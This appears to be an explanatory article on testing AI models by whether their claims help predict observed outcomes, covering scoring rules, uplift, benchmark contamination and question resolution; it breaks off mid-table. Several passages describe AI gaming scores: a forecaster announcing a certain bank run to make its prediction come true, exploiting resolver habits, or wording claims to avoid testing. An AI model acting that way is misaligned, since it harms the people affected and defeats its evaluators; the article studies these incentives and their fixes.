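# World-in-the-loop evaluation: testing whether an AI model's claims help predict the world

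## What it means to test claims against the world

World-in-the-loop evaluation tests an AI model by checking whether its claims help predict what people later observe. It relies on observations, such as an election result or the outcome of an experiment, whereas most tests of language models compare answers with a key written beforehand. The name comes from TruthSeekingGym, an open-source framework for evaluating and training language models that grew out of a fellowship project at the AI company Anthropic and appeared in January 2026. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, the post that introduced the framework, defines the evaluation with the question "Are the model's claims useful for making accurate predictions about the world?"

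The post lists this measure beside five others. One is accuracy on questions with known answers. The other four measure signs of good or bad reasoning, such as whether a model reasons worse after the user voices an opinion, or whether its answers to some questions help predict its answers to others. Some of the framework's question sets have no known answers. A test against the world seems most useful for these, since it only requires that the answer bear on something observable.

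The *model under test* is the AI system whose statements are being tested, and a *claim* is any statement it makes, in words or as a probability.

### Copernicus and the vague answer

According to *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, the page that gathers the project's posts, it started from a complaint that the models of the time could do mathematics, coding and literature reviews, but not good philosophy or good theoretical work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Philosophy mostly lacks the quick checks on an answer that mathematics and code have.

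*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the post that reports the project's findings, illustrates the problem with an imaginary chatbot. The year is 1543, Copernicus has just published the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and somebody asks "LatGPT", a model trained on vast amounts of church text, whether Copernicus is right. The post gives three possible answers, each with the reasoning behind it:

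- **Dishonest.** The model reasons that the theory is probably correct but that the user, a clergyman, will be angry to hear it. It replies that the theory is false.
- **Honest but not truth-seeking.** The model reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and says so.
- **Honest and truth-seeking.** The model reasons that astronomical data are a better guide than the Pope. It replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

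A perfect lie detector would catch a dishonest answer but not an honest mistake. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) draws this distinction by calling a system honest if it believes what it says, and truthful if what it says is true. The paper prefers truthfulness as a standard, partly because applying it doesn't require settling what it means for an AI to believe something. It also warns that a system rewarded for saying something false could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. But a truthfulness standard needs a judge who knows what is true, and the paper expects judging to get harder as AI improves. In the limit, it suggests, the human judge might resemble a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

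LatGPT's examiners would have been in much the same position. Using a key based on the doctrine in the model's training text, they would have marked both the dishonest answer and the sincere mistake correct, and the truth-seeking answer wrong. The recorded positions of the planets did not depend on doctrine, and a person who understood neither theory could still have compared them with each theory's predictions.

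The measure was meant to catch the last of the seven failures the post describes, which is writing in such a vague or evasive way that nothing could disprove the statement and nothing follows from it about the real world. Suppose LatGPT had replied that heliocentrism raises deep questions about humanity's place in creation. That reply is neither a lie nor false, so it passes checks for honesty and truthfulness. But it is useless to someone who has to predict where Mars will be next month, so a test of predictive usefulness would give it a score of about zero, which seems right.

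### When the model gives the forecast itself

The simplest way to run such a test is to turn the claim into a forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a standing benchmark that tests models this way.

Someone first writes a question with a yes-or-no answer, a date, and a source that will settle it. For example, one question template in ForecastBench is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date, with a database of armed conflict and protest as the source. The model under test then gives a probability before a deadline. The time between forecast and outcome is called the *horizon*, and ForecastBench uses eight horizons for questions of this sort, from seven days to ten years. When the date arrives, the organisers look up what happened and record it as a yes or a no, which is called *resolution*. They then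 turn the probability and the outcome into a score and average the scores over many questions.

The usual score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is the mark of knowing nothing. For a sense of scale, the human crowd scored 0.15 on the forecasting questions in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, and the eight models tested there, all of them now old, ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. (Some papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers.)

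The Brier score squares the difference so that forecasters do best by reporting the true chance as accurately as they can. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A score is a *proper scoring rule* if no other report does better on average than the true chance, and "strictly proper" if no other report does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that dishonest forecasters could not game. The unsquared difference is not a proper scoring rule. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster would average an error of 0.42, while one who exaggerated to 100% would average 0.30, a better score.

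The other common choice is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, this score ranks forecasters by the product of the probabilities they gave to everything that occurred. If even one outcome that a forecaster called impossible happens, the score is therefore infinitely bad, whereas the Brier score for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

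The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. For events that happen 95% of the time, a forecaster who always says 99.9% averages a Brier score of 0.050 and beats one who always says 80%, who averages 0.070 (lower is better). On the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, the first forecaster averages 0.35 and loses to the second, who averages 0.29, because this score penalizes the overconfident forecaster so heavily for the rare misses. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so a comparison between models can depend on which score the testers chose.

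A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. Calibration is desirable but reveals little by itself. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out the standard decomposition, in which the average of a proper score (lower is better) equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones, and uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives only the overall frequency. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% each time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.25. Another says 90% for fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 5 happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. The constant 50% is like the vague answer about humanity's place in creation, because no pattern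 of outcomes counts against it and nobody learns anything from it.

### When a second forecaster reads the claim

Most of what models write contains no probabilities, so a *second forecaster*, who may be a person or another model, has to turn a diagnosis, an explanation or an argument into a forecast. The testers measure how much the claim improves the second forecaster's score.

The testers again begin with a question whose outcome is hidden from everyone making forecasts. The second forecaster reads the background and states a probability. It also forecasts from the same background with the claim added; if it is a model, this can be a separate run, so that the earlier number does not influence the later one. Once the outcome is known, the testers score both forecasts and subtract:

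uplift = (score without the claim) − (score with the claim)

Lower scores are better, so a positive uplift means the claim helped. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to scientific explanations. Its second forecaster predicts the result of a planned experiment from either the description alone or the description plus an AI agent's explanation of why a change should matter. The paper also adds a control, a *donor explanation* taken from another case. If the donor explanation helps as much as the one written for the experiment, the gain does not come from the agent's understanding of that experiment.

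When the second forecaster is a language model, testers can skip the explicit question. Such a model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so one can ask how much more probable the true text becomes once the claim is in view. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, calls this *likelihood lift*. Let X be the visible part of a technical paper, Y the hidden text that follows, Z what the model under test wrote to help predict it, and T the length of Y in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The lift is

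(1/T) log p(Y | X, Z) − (1/T) log p(Y | X)

which is an uplift in the logarithmic score, averaged per token. No human has to label or grade anything.

The observation used to test a claim need not lie in the future. It must be unavailable to the model under test when it makes its claim and to the second forecaster when it makes its prediction, and an event that has not yet happened is the safest case. In Ranard's test, the hidden text already existed when the model made its claim. The same was true in a version that TruthSeekingGym tried without success, where the second forecaster had to predict information such as the outcome of web searches.

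A small example shows how uplift behaves. A second forecaster puts an event at 40%, reads a claim, and moves to 70%.

| | Brier score before (40%) | Brier score after (70%) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.36 | 0.09 | +0.27 |
| It does not happen | 0.16 | 0.49 | −0.33 |

If the true chance is q, the average uplift is 0.27q − 0.33(1 − q), or 0.60q − 0.33. This is positive only when q exceeds 55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The midpoint is the threshold for any two forecasts under the Brier score, so a claim helps on average if it leaves the second forecaster closer to the true chance than before. A claim can therefore do harm even if it moves the forecast in the right direction. If the true chance is 50%, the original 40% was too low, but raising it to 70% makes the forecast worse because the error grows from 10 points to 20. The logarithmic score gives almost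 the same threshold here, about 55.3%, but it penalizes forecasts near 0% or 100% more heavily when they are wrong. A jump from 40% to 99% helps on average when the true chance is above 69.5% under the Brier score, but only when it is above about 82% under the logarithmic score.

The example also shows how noisy the measure is. If the true chance is 60%, the claim is mildly useful and the average uplift is 0.03, but any single question yields either +0.27 or −0.33. It would take close to 400 independent questions of this kind for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the true chance were 70%, exactly the second forecaster's estimate after seeing the claim, about 40 would be enough.

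An uplift near zero is also hard to interpret. The claim may be empty, true but already known to the second forecaster, or true and new but ignored. Ning and colleagues therefore treat their measure as relative to the forecaster, the target, the scoring rule and the mix of tasks. This problem doesn't arise when a model makes its own forecasts, because a bad score can't then be due to how another forecaster used its text.

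### How this differs from a static benchmark

A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of questions whose answers were known when the set was written. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The most important difference from a test against the world is who knows the answers and when. Anyone can now look up the answers to MMLU, whereas ForecastBench contains only questions that nobody can answer when the forecasts are submitted.

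Published answers find their way into training data, a problem known as contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions and found signs of contamination in 13.8% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that had been a standard yardstick for coding. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The trend does not seem to be improving: *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a sharp worsening within a single month, reaching down to base models that have had no further training. No training set can contain the result of an event that has not happened.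 (Tests that put a model at a past date give up some of this protection.)

Answer keys can also be wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 SWE-bench problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. To pass one problem, a program had to contain a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. Widely used medical test sets also contain wrong labels, according to *From Small to Large* (2026). An event can't be mislabelled in quite this way, but people can still make mistakes when they word the question or record the outcome.

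Most static benchmarks require a single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the evaluations behind several popular leaderboards and finds that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model that is 30% sure does better to guess than to admit doubt. This contrast with world-in-the-loop evaluation reflects habit more than principle, since a benchmark author could ask for probabilities about known facts and apply the Brier score. The categories also overlap in the other direction, since Ranard presents likelihood lift as a static benchmark, with 1,363 equations cut off partway through.

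The best argument for testing claims against the world is that it covers questions no answer key can, such as whether a new theory is right or how an experiment nobody has run will turn out. These are the questions people would most like a capable AI to help with. But a claim can be tested this way only if it bears on something people can observe, preferably soon. This limit is awkward for TruthSeekingGym, the project that coined the term "world-in-the-loop", because it was motivated by philosophy and conceptual alignment research, which offer fewer such observations than almost any other fields.

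Static benchmarks are much faster and cheaper to run than tests on live forecasts. A laboratory can run one on the day a model is finished, run it again after every change, and give identical questions to models released years apart. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that scoring live forecasts can take months or years, which makes it impractical for quick evaluation. ForecastBench shortens the wait on questions from prediction markets by scoring forecasts against the latest crowd estimate until the real outcome arrives, but these interim scores measure agreement with the crowd. There is little reason to wait for events when testing mathematics or code, because a checker can verify the answers directly.

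Static benchmarks are also much less exposed to luck. A model that knows a fact gets the question right every time, while a perfect forecaster who gives events a 70% chance still gets a Brier score of 0.49 on the three in ten that don't happen. The outcomes of forecasting questions also tend to be correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 facing many questions about American politics in 2025, when each side has an even chance of winning the presidential election. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every other question as though that candidate had won. Under a proper scoring rule, this does worse on average than giving honest probabilities. But it has an even chance of an excellent score, so it is much more likely to put the forecaster first on a leaderboard than calibrated forecasting is.

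## Turning a statement into a question that events can settle

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a chatbot about the American housing market, and its answer includes "Lower interest rates will not revive home building next year." Nobody can score this statement yet, because it has no number, no source and no definition of "revive", even though most people would feel able to say a year later whether it had come true.

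### From the sentence to a score

The first step is to extract the claims. This sentence contains three: interest rates will fall, home building will stay weak, and cheaper borrowing isn't enough to change that. The claim that building will stay weak is the easiest to test.

"Home building" has to become something that somebody measures. The US Census Bureau estimates each month how many housing units builders have started, and early each year it publishes a first estimate for the whole of the previous year. That supplies a source and a date. The Bureau later revises its estimates, so the question must say which version counts. "Revive" needs a threshold, and here the tester simply has to choose. With a threshold of 10%, the question becomes:

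> Will the number of US housing units started in 2027 be at least 10% higher than in 2026, according to the first full-year estimate that the Census Bureau publishes in 2028?

Questions used in practice are similar. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes one about whether a named government report will put coal's share of US electricity generation in October 2025 at 16.00% or more. A careful writer also says what happens if the source fails. A government shutdown in late 2025 stopped data collection for another of the paper's questions, so testers had to *annul* it, or drop it without a score.

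Two careful people can turn the sentence about housing into different questions. Ana writes the question above. Ben thinks "home building" ordinarily means houses, so he keeps the 10% threshold but counts only single-family homes. Suppose builders start 900,000 single-family homes and 450,000 apartments in 2026, then 1,008,000 and 396,000 in 2027 (these figures are invented). Neither person has made a mistake, but Ana concludes that the model was right because total starts rose by only 4%, while Ben concludes that it was wrong because single-family starts rose by 12%.

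The table adds two more questions that a reasonable person might write, with invented probabilities from the model under test.

| Question about 2027 | Model's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total starts up at least 10%? (Ana) | 10% | No (+4%) | 0.01 |
| Single-family starts up at least 10%? (Ben) | 15% | Yes (+12%) | 0.72 |
| Total starts up at all? | 40% | Yes (+4%) | 0.36 |
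| Fourth-quarter building permits up at least 10% on a year earlier? | 15% | No (+6%) | 0.02 |

The model looks excellent on Ana's question and terrible on Ben's. Its average score over all four questions is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The four outcomes also come from one housing market in one year, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

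A second forecaster doesn't remove the problem. Suppose reading the sentence moves this forecaster from 20% to 10% on Ana's question and from 25% to 15% on Ben's. The uplift is then +0.03 for Ana and −0.16 for Ben.

One remedy is to ask for a probability distribution over the number of starts. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for such forecasts, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so nobody has to pick 10%. But Ana and Ben would still disagree about apartments. The testers could ask the model what it meant before the outcome is known, or they could have several people write questions independently and report how much the score varies between them. Using several question writers seems better, since a claim is vague if its score depends heavily on who wrote the question.

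### Vague words and verbal probabilities

The words "will not" are also vague, because they could mean a 5% or a 20% chance that building revives. If it does revive, the Brier score is 0.90 on the first reading and 0.64 on the second.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the classic case in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a table that tied each phrase to a range of probabilities, with "probable" meaning roughly 75%.

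Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner make a related complaint in *Superforecasting* (2015). One of their examples is the 2007 remark by Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of gaining any significant market share. The remark gives no date, and Ballmer could have meant a share of all mobile phones or only of smartphones. "Significant" is also as open to argument as "revive".

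A tester can ask a language model to restate its claim as a probability, but that probability is a new claim and may not match the impression the original text gave readers. A fixed table like Kent's, which assigns probabilities to phrases, treats every model alike but ignores context. No conversion is needed when a second forecaster reads the original text and makes predictions, because the test measures how the text affects a reader's forecasts. If readers interpret "will not" differently, their forecasts will reflect that.

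### Claims with a condition or a cause

The sentence about housing also mentions interest rates, so Ana could make a rate cut a condition of the question: "If the Federal Reserve lowers its target rate by at least half a percentage point by 30 June 2027, will housing starts rise by at least 10%?" If the Federal Reserve doesn't cut the rate by that much by then, Ana would annul the question.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) divides the correctness of a conditional forecast into two parts. A forecast is *observationally correct* if it gives the right probabilities under conditions that can still occur, and *counterfactually correct* if it does so under conditions that cannot. Outcomes can test only observational correctness. If a rate cut never comes, the evaluation therefore loses a data point,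 and the forecaster could also have written anything about the cut without getting a worse score under any ordinary scoring rule.

Even when the condition does occur, the question tests less than the sentence asserted. "Lower rates will not revive building" is a claim about cause, and central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is weak. Suppose there is a 30% chance of recession. The Federal Reserve cuts rates with a probability of 90% in a recession and 30% otherwise. The chances of a building revival are:

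| | Rates cut | Rates not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 5% | 2% |
| No recession | 30% | 20% |

Cutting rates raises the chance of a revival in both rows. But most cuts come in recessions, so the overall chance of a revival is 16% with a cut and 19% without one. A model that reports both numbers accurately will get the best possible expected score, but a careless reader will conclude from them that rate cuts hurt home building.

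Testers can get closer to testing the causal claim by finding many similar cases, such as countries whose central banks made different choices in similar conditions. Choosing the condition at random is better still. Laboratories and websites can assign treatments this way, though central banks won't set interest rates at random. If every option has a known, nonzero chance of selection, testers can divide each score by the selected option's chance, so that all options count equally on average. For example, if an option with a 5% chance is selected, its score is multiplied by 20.

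### Claims about the distant future

Suppose the chatbot had instead written that today's high rates will leave the country short of homes in 2045. Anyone who wants to evaluate a model now cannot wait until then to find out whether the claim was right. The usual substitute is an interim indicator, meaning an earlier event that is relevant to the later one, but informative indicators are hard to find.

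Suppose a forecaster gives the shortage a 20% chance. An indicator that resolves in 2030 has a 40% chance of a "yes", which would raise the forecast to 35%. A "no" would lower it to 10%. Learning the answer improves the forecaster's expected Brier score on the 2045 question by 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015. If the answers moved the forecast only to 21.5% or 19%, the improvement would be a hundred times smaller, and the indicator would hardly be worth tracking.

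*Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a method based on this idea. In interviews, experts on AI risk named nearer events that would change their minds about a distant outcome. The events form a branching diagram with a conditional probability at each step. The report compared the resulting questions with popular AI questions on forecasting platforms by how much each would move skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The tree questions that resolve by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones.

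A tree still depends on someone's judgment of how informative the early event is about the late one, and nobody can check that judgment until the outcome of the late event is known. A model that does well on the 2030 indicator has shown skill only at predicting 2030. The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). As *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, one aim was to find out whether accuracy on short-term questions is linked to long-term forecasts. Even a clear link would be indirect evidence, because it would show what accurate forecasters believe about the distant future but not whether they are right.

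*Reciprocal scoring* evaluates forecasts without using the outcome. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed it in 2021 for questions that will resolve too late or never, and applied it to the effects of policies on Covid deaths. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, and closer predictions score better. If the forecasters expect the other group to reason carefully, the best way to predict its median is to reason carefully too.

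Reciprocal scoring can show that a model predicts expert opinion well, but it can't reward a model for a correct claim that the experts have missed, which was much of the reason for testing claims against the world. In the case of LatGPT, the imaginary chatbot of 1543, if two panels of scholars had tried to predict each other's views on Copernicus, the best-scoring answer would have been that the Sun goes round the Earth.

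### Crowd forecasts as interim answers

ForecastBench's interim scores apply a milder version of the same idea by comparing a model's forecast with the latest crowd forecast. How far these scores can be trusted depends on how accurate crowd forecasts are.

For a 2026 paper in PNAS, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues collected about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a price of 70 cents on the dollar amounts to a 70% forecast. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in full in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were highly calibrated overall. The pattern held across all four platforms and many subjects, with horizons from hours to years.

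According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the crowds overestimated the chances of events concerning military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those concerning elections. These exceptions matter for testing AI models, because if a model's forecasts about technology were unbiased, its probabilities would look too low compared with such a crowd's.

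Good calibration also doesn't show that a crowd knows much. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) makes this objection to the PNAS paper. But when Decker compared Brier scores, the prediction markets consistently beat the alternative forecasts, except those from sports-betting markets.

Scoring a model against a crowd's forecast before the outcome is known can mislead testers when the model's forecast is better informed, even if the crowd is well informed and perfectly calibrated. Suppose the crowd puts the chance of an event at 40%, the model puts it at 70%, and 70% is correct. Under squared error, where lower is better, the model will average 0.21 against real outcomes and the crowd 0.30, so the model is better by 0.09. Scored against the crowd's 40%, the model gets (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, while a model that copied the crowd would get 0. The interim score therefore makes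 the better model look worse by 0.09, the same margin by which it beats the crowd on real outcomes.

The crowd is a fair stand-in only if its forecasts stay calibrated even after one learns the model's output, which means that output must add no useful information to what the crowd already has. This assumption was reasonable when models were clearly worse than crowds, but it becomes less reasonable as models improve.

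A partial fix is to use the crowd's forecast from a later date. If a model forecasts 70% in January and the crowd moves from 40% then to 65% by June, scoring against the June figure gives the model credit for most of its early difference from the crowd. NEWSru.co.il reports that the crowds' accuracy rose as events approached, mainly because they got better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. Later crowd forecasts should therefore be better substitutes, though they require a longer wait.

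### Which claims get a score

Some claims can never be settled by events. "High interest rates are unfair to young families" is partly a moral judgment. "Building would have recovered in 2026 if rates had fallen sooner" is about what would have happened under different conditions. Both are related to things we can observe, such as the share of young families who own a home, but a model can be right about those and wrong about the original claim. An evaluation should leave such claims unscored and report how many there were.

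If the testers drop the claims that are hard to resolve and don't report it, the average score can be very misleading. For example, a model might make 100 claims in its essays about the economy. Twenty are easy to resolve, mostly because they are safe ("the Federal Reserve will hold its scheduled meetings"), and the model gets nearly all of them right. Its score is then close to perfect, but it leaves out the 80 claims that readers cared about. A model trained on such a score could learn to word its interesting claims so that nobody can test them.

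*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a real project of the same name that has a version of this problem. The project uses AI to find predictions in the work of public figures and mark them right or wrong. It ranks people by the Wilson score, which favors a good success rate on many predictions over a slightly better one on a few. On the usual formula, 80 correct out of 100 scores about 0.71, while 9 out of 10 scores about 0.60. Tabarrok, an economist, was surprised to be ranked first, and cautions that the AI sometimes seems to count remarks about current events as predictions. Such remarks are easier to get right than forecasts, and the Wilson score can't correct for that because it adjusts only for small numbers of predictions.

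The best way to avoid biased selection is to choose the claims before anybody knows the outcomes, preferably at random from everything the model wrote, and to publish the share that led to a usable question. It also helps to show the failures, which is why Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) leaves annulled questions visible. Testers who use a second forecaster don't need to drop vague claims. They can fix a set of questions on the topic in advance and give the second forecaster the model's whole answer. Evasive passages then produce roughly zero uplift and lower the average.

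### How often automatic question writers and resolvers go wrong

Writing and resolving questions by hand is slow, so testers increasingly give both jobs to language models. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch published a detailed audit of their own system, in which AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top grade on all three, and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of those drafted.

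Outside forecasters then rated 149 of these questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert also resolved 100 questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found that three needed annulment. From this, the paper estimates an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% for questions that people wrote for Metaculus. The paper's claim that 96% of its questions are verifiable and unambiguous is based on these annulments, and it seems a little high given that the forecasters rejected 8%.

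Some flaws depend on timing. One published example was whether the US government would have a shutdown of at least five consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The system drafted its questions around the end of September. A shutdown began on 1 October and was still under way on 21 October, when the agents began researching their forecasts, so the answer was already yes.

The system used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve the questions, and one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements, which arose on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The system was wrong on four of the 100 questions that the expert also resolved. It recorded one false yes and one false no, and answered two questions that it should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

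The resolvers struggle most to confirm that something obscure did *not* happen. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so an agent that found no news of one could safely conclude that it hadn't happened. But one question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to a sanctions list, and finding no news of that is little evidence either way. The Gemini agents got that question wrong. On their own, they would also have annulled none of the 1,499 questions.

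Such mistakes slightly change what the score rewards. A proper scoring rule favours the true probability of whatever answer the testers *record*. If a resolver records "no" whenever a search finds nothing, the best-scoring forecast on an obscure question is lower than the event's true probability, and a model that has learned the resolver's habits will outscore one that knows only about the world. This is more of a worry when the same model both forecasts and resolves. In this study, Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and had the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Shared mistakes probably don't explain the gap, because with two wrong yes-or-no answers per hundred questions, the two models' forecasts would have had to differ by nearly 40 percentage points on just those questions to produce it.

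The way the system writes questions also skews the answers toward no. Only 29% resolved as yes, partly because many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, which almost never happened. A forecaster who answered 29% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.21, so testers should compare models on this set with that score rather than with the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

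### Claims that change their own outcome

If a widely used chatbot tells builders that demand will stay weak, some of them may build less and help make the claim true. A warning can instead lead people to prevent what it predicts. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative*.

Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no single probability can be correct. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the policymakers decide.

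In other cases several forecasts would be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if a run seems likely. When the AI reports a probability p, the actual chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

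The report equals the actual chance at 10%, 60% and 90%. These are *fixed points*, forecasts that are accurate once people have reacted to them. The expected Brier scores for these three reports and for a report of 100% are disturbing.

| AI's report | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

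An AI gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. If it had said 10%, the chance of a run would have been exactly 10%, and the bank would probably have been safe. The logarithmic score doesn't help much, since the best report under that score is about 97%.

This is because the forecaster can now influence the chance term in the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), where q is the true chance. The forecaster can shrink this term by making the outcome more predictable, while accepting a small inaccuracy in the other term, (p − q)². Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except when it is exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

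This incentive matters only for a system that pursues its score, for instance because developers trained it on that score and its forecasts influenced the outcomes it learned from. A model that is only being tested has no such reason to cause bank runs. Its testers still face a milder problem, because if people heed a warning and prevent the event, the warning will count as a bad forecast.

Several fixes change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a rule can be designed so that the forecast with the best expected score is arbitrarily close to a fixed point. No rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022) adds audits to the model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

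Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts alone don't solve the incentive problem, because under ordinary scoring rules the correct conditional forecast still doesn't always get the best score. One of their solutions is to score only the distance between the forecast, p, and the chance it brought about, q. For the Brier score, this means keeping only (p − q)². The tester never sees q, but can estimate the distance from repeated outcomes. If two independent events follow from the same forecast, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ recorded as 0 or 1, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². This could work for a forecast shown to thousands of separate customers, but a newspaper's forecast about one bank has only one outcome.

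Another approach is to keep the forecast from influencing the outcome that settles it. Short horizons help. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who looked only a short time ahead, before new public-health measures could have much effect. In an ordinary evaluation, the testers can keep the forecasts sealed until the question is resolved.

The *counterfactual oracle*, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, extends this to an AI whose answers people do want to read. A random device occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and the operators score the AI only on those hidden answers. Readers' reactions can't affect the score, so the AI can't raise it by steering them. Its best answer describes what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. Policymakers can learn from it how many cases to expect in the pandemic if they do nothing, but it may be of limited use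 to the bank's depositors once they have read it.

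## When usefulness for prediction is a sign of truth

Suppose the testers have a clear question and an undisputed outcome, and the second forecaster's score improved after it read a claim from the model under test. It is often reasonable to conclude that the claim was true, but this depends on how the second forecaster interprets the claim and what it knows about the source.

### Uplift as information

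The theory is simplest for an ideal Bayesian reader, who knows how often each possible claim goes with each possible outcome and updates its probabilities accordingly. Let B be what this reader already knows, C the claim and Y the outcome. Under the logarithmic score, the expected uplift is

E[log p(Y | B, C) − log p(Y | B)] = I(C; Y | B)

The right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the claim and the outcome, given the background. It is never negative, and it is zero when the claim adds nothing to what the reader already knew about the outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a claim that completely settles an even-odds question provides one bit.

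Suppose a source answers yes or no about even-odds events and is right 80% of the time. The reader raises the probability of the source's answer from 50% to 80%. The reader gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits when the source is right and loses 1.32 bits when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.

Now take a source that is *wrong* 80% of the time. A reader who knows this hears "yes", moves to 20%, and gains the same 0.28 bits. (The Brier score shows the same pattern, with an uplift of 0.09 from either source.) Other readers fare differently:

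| Reader | Source right 80% of the time | Source wrong 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
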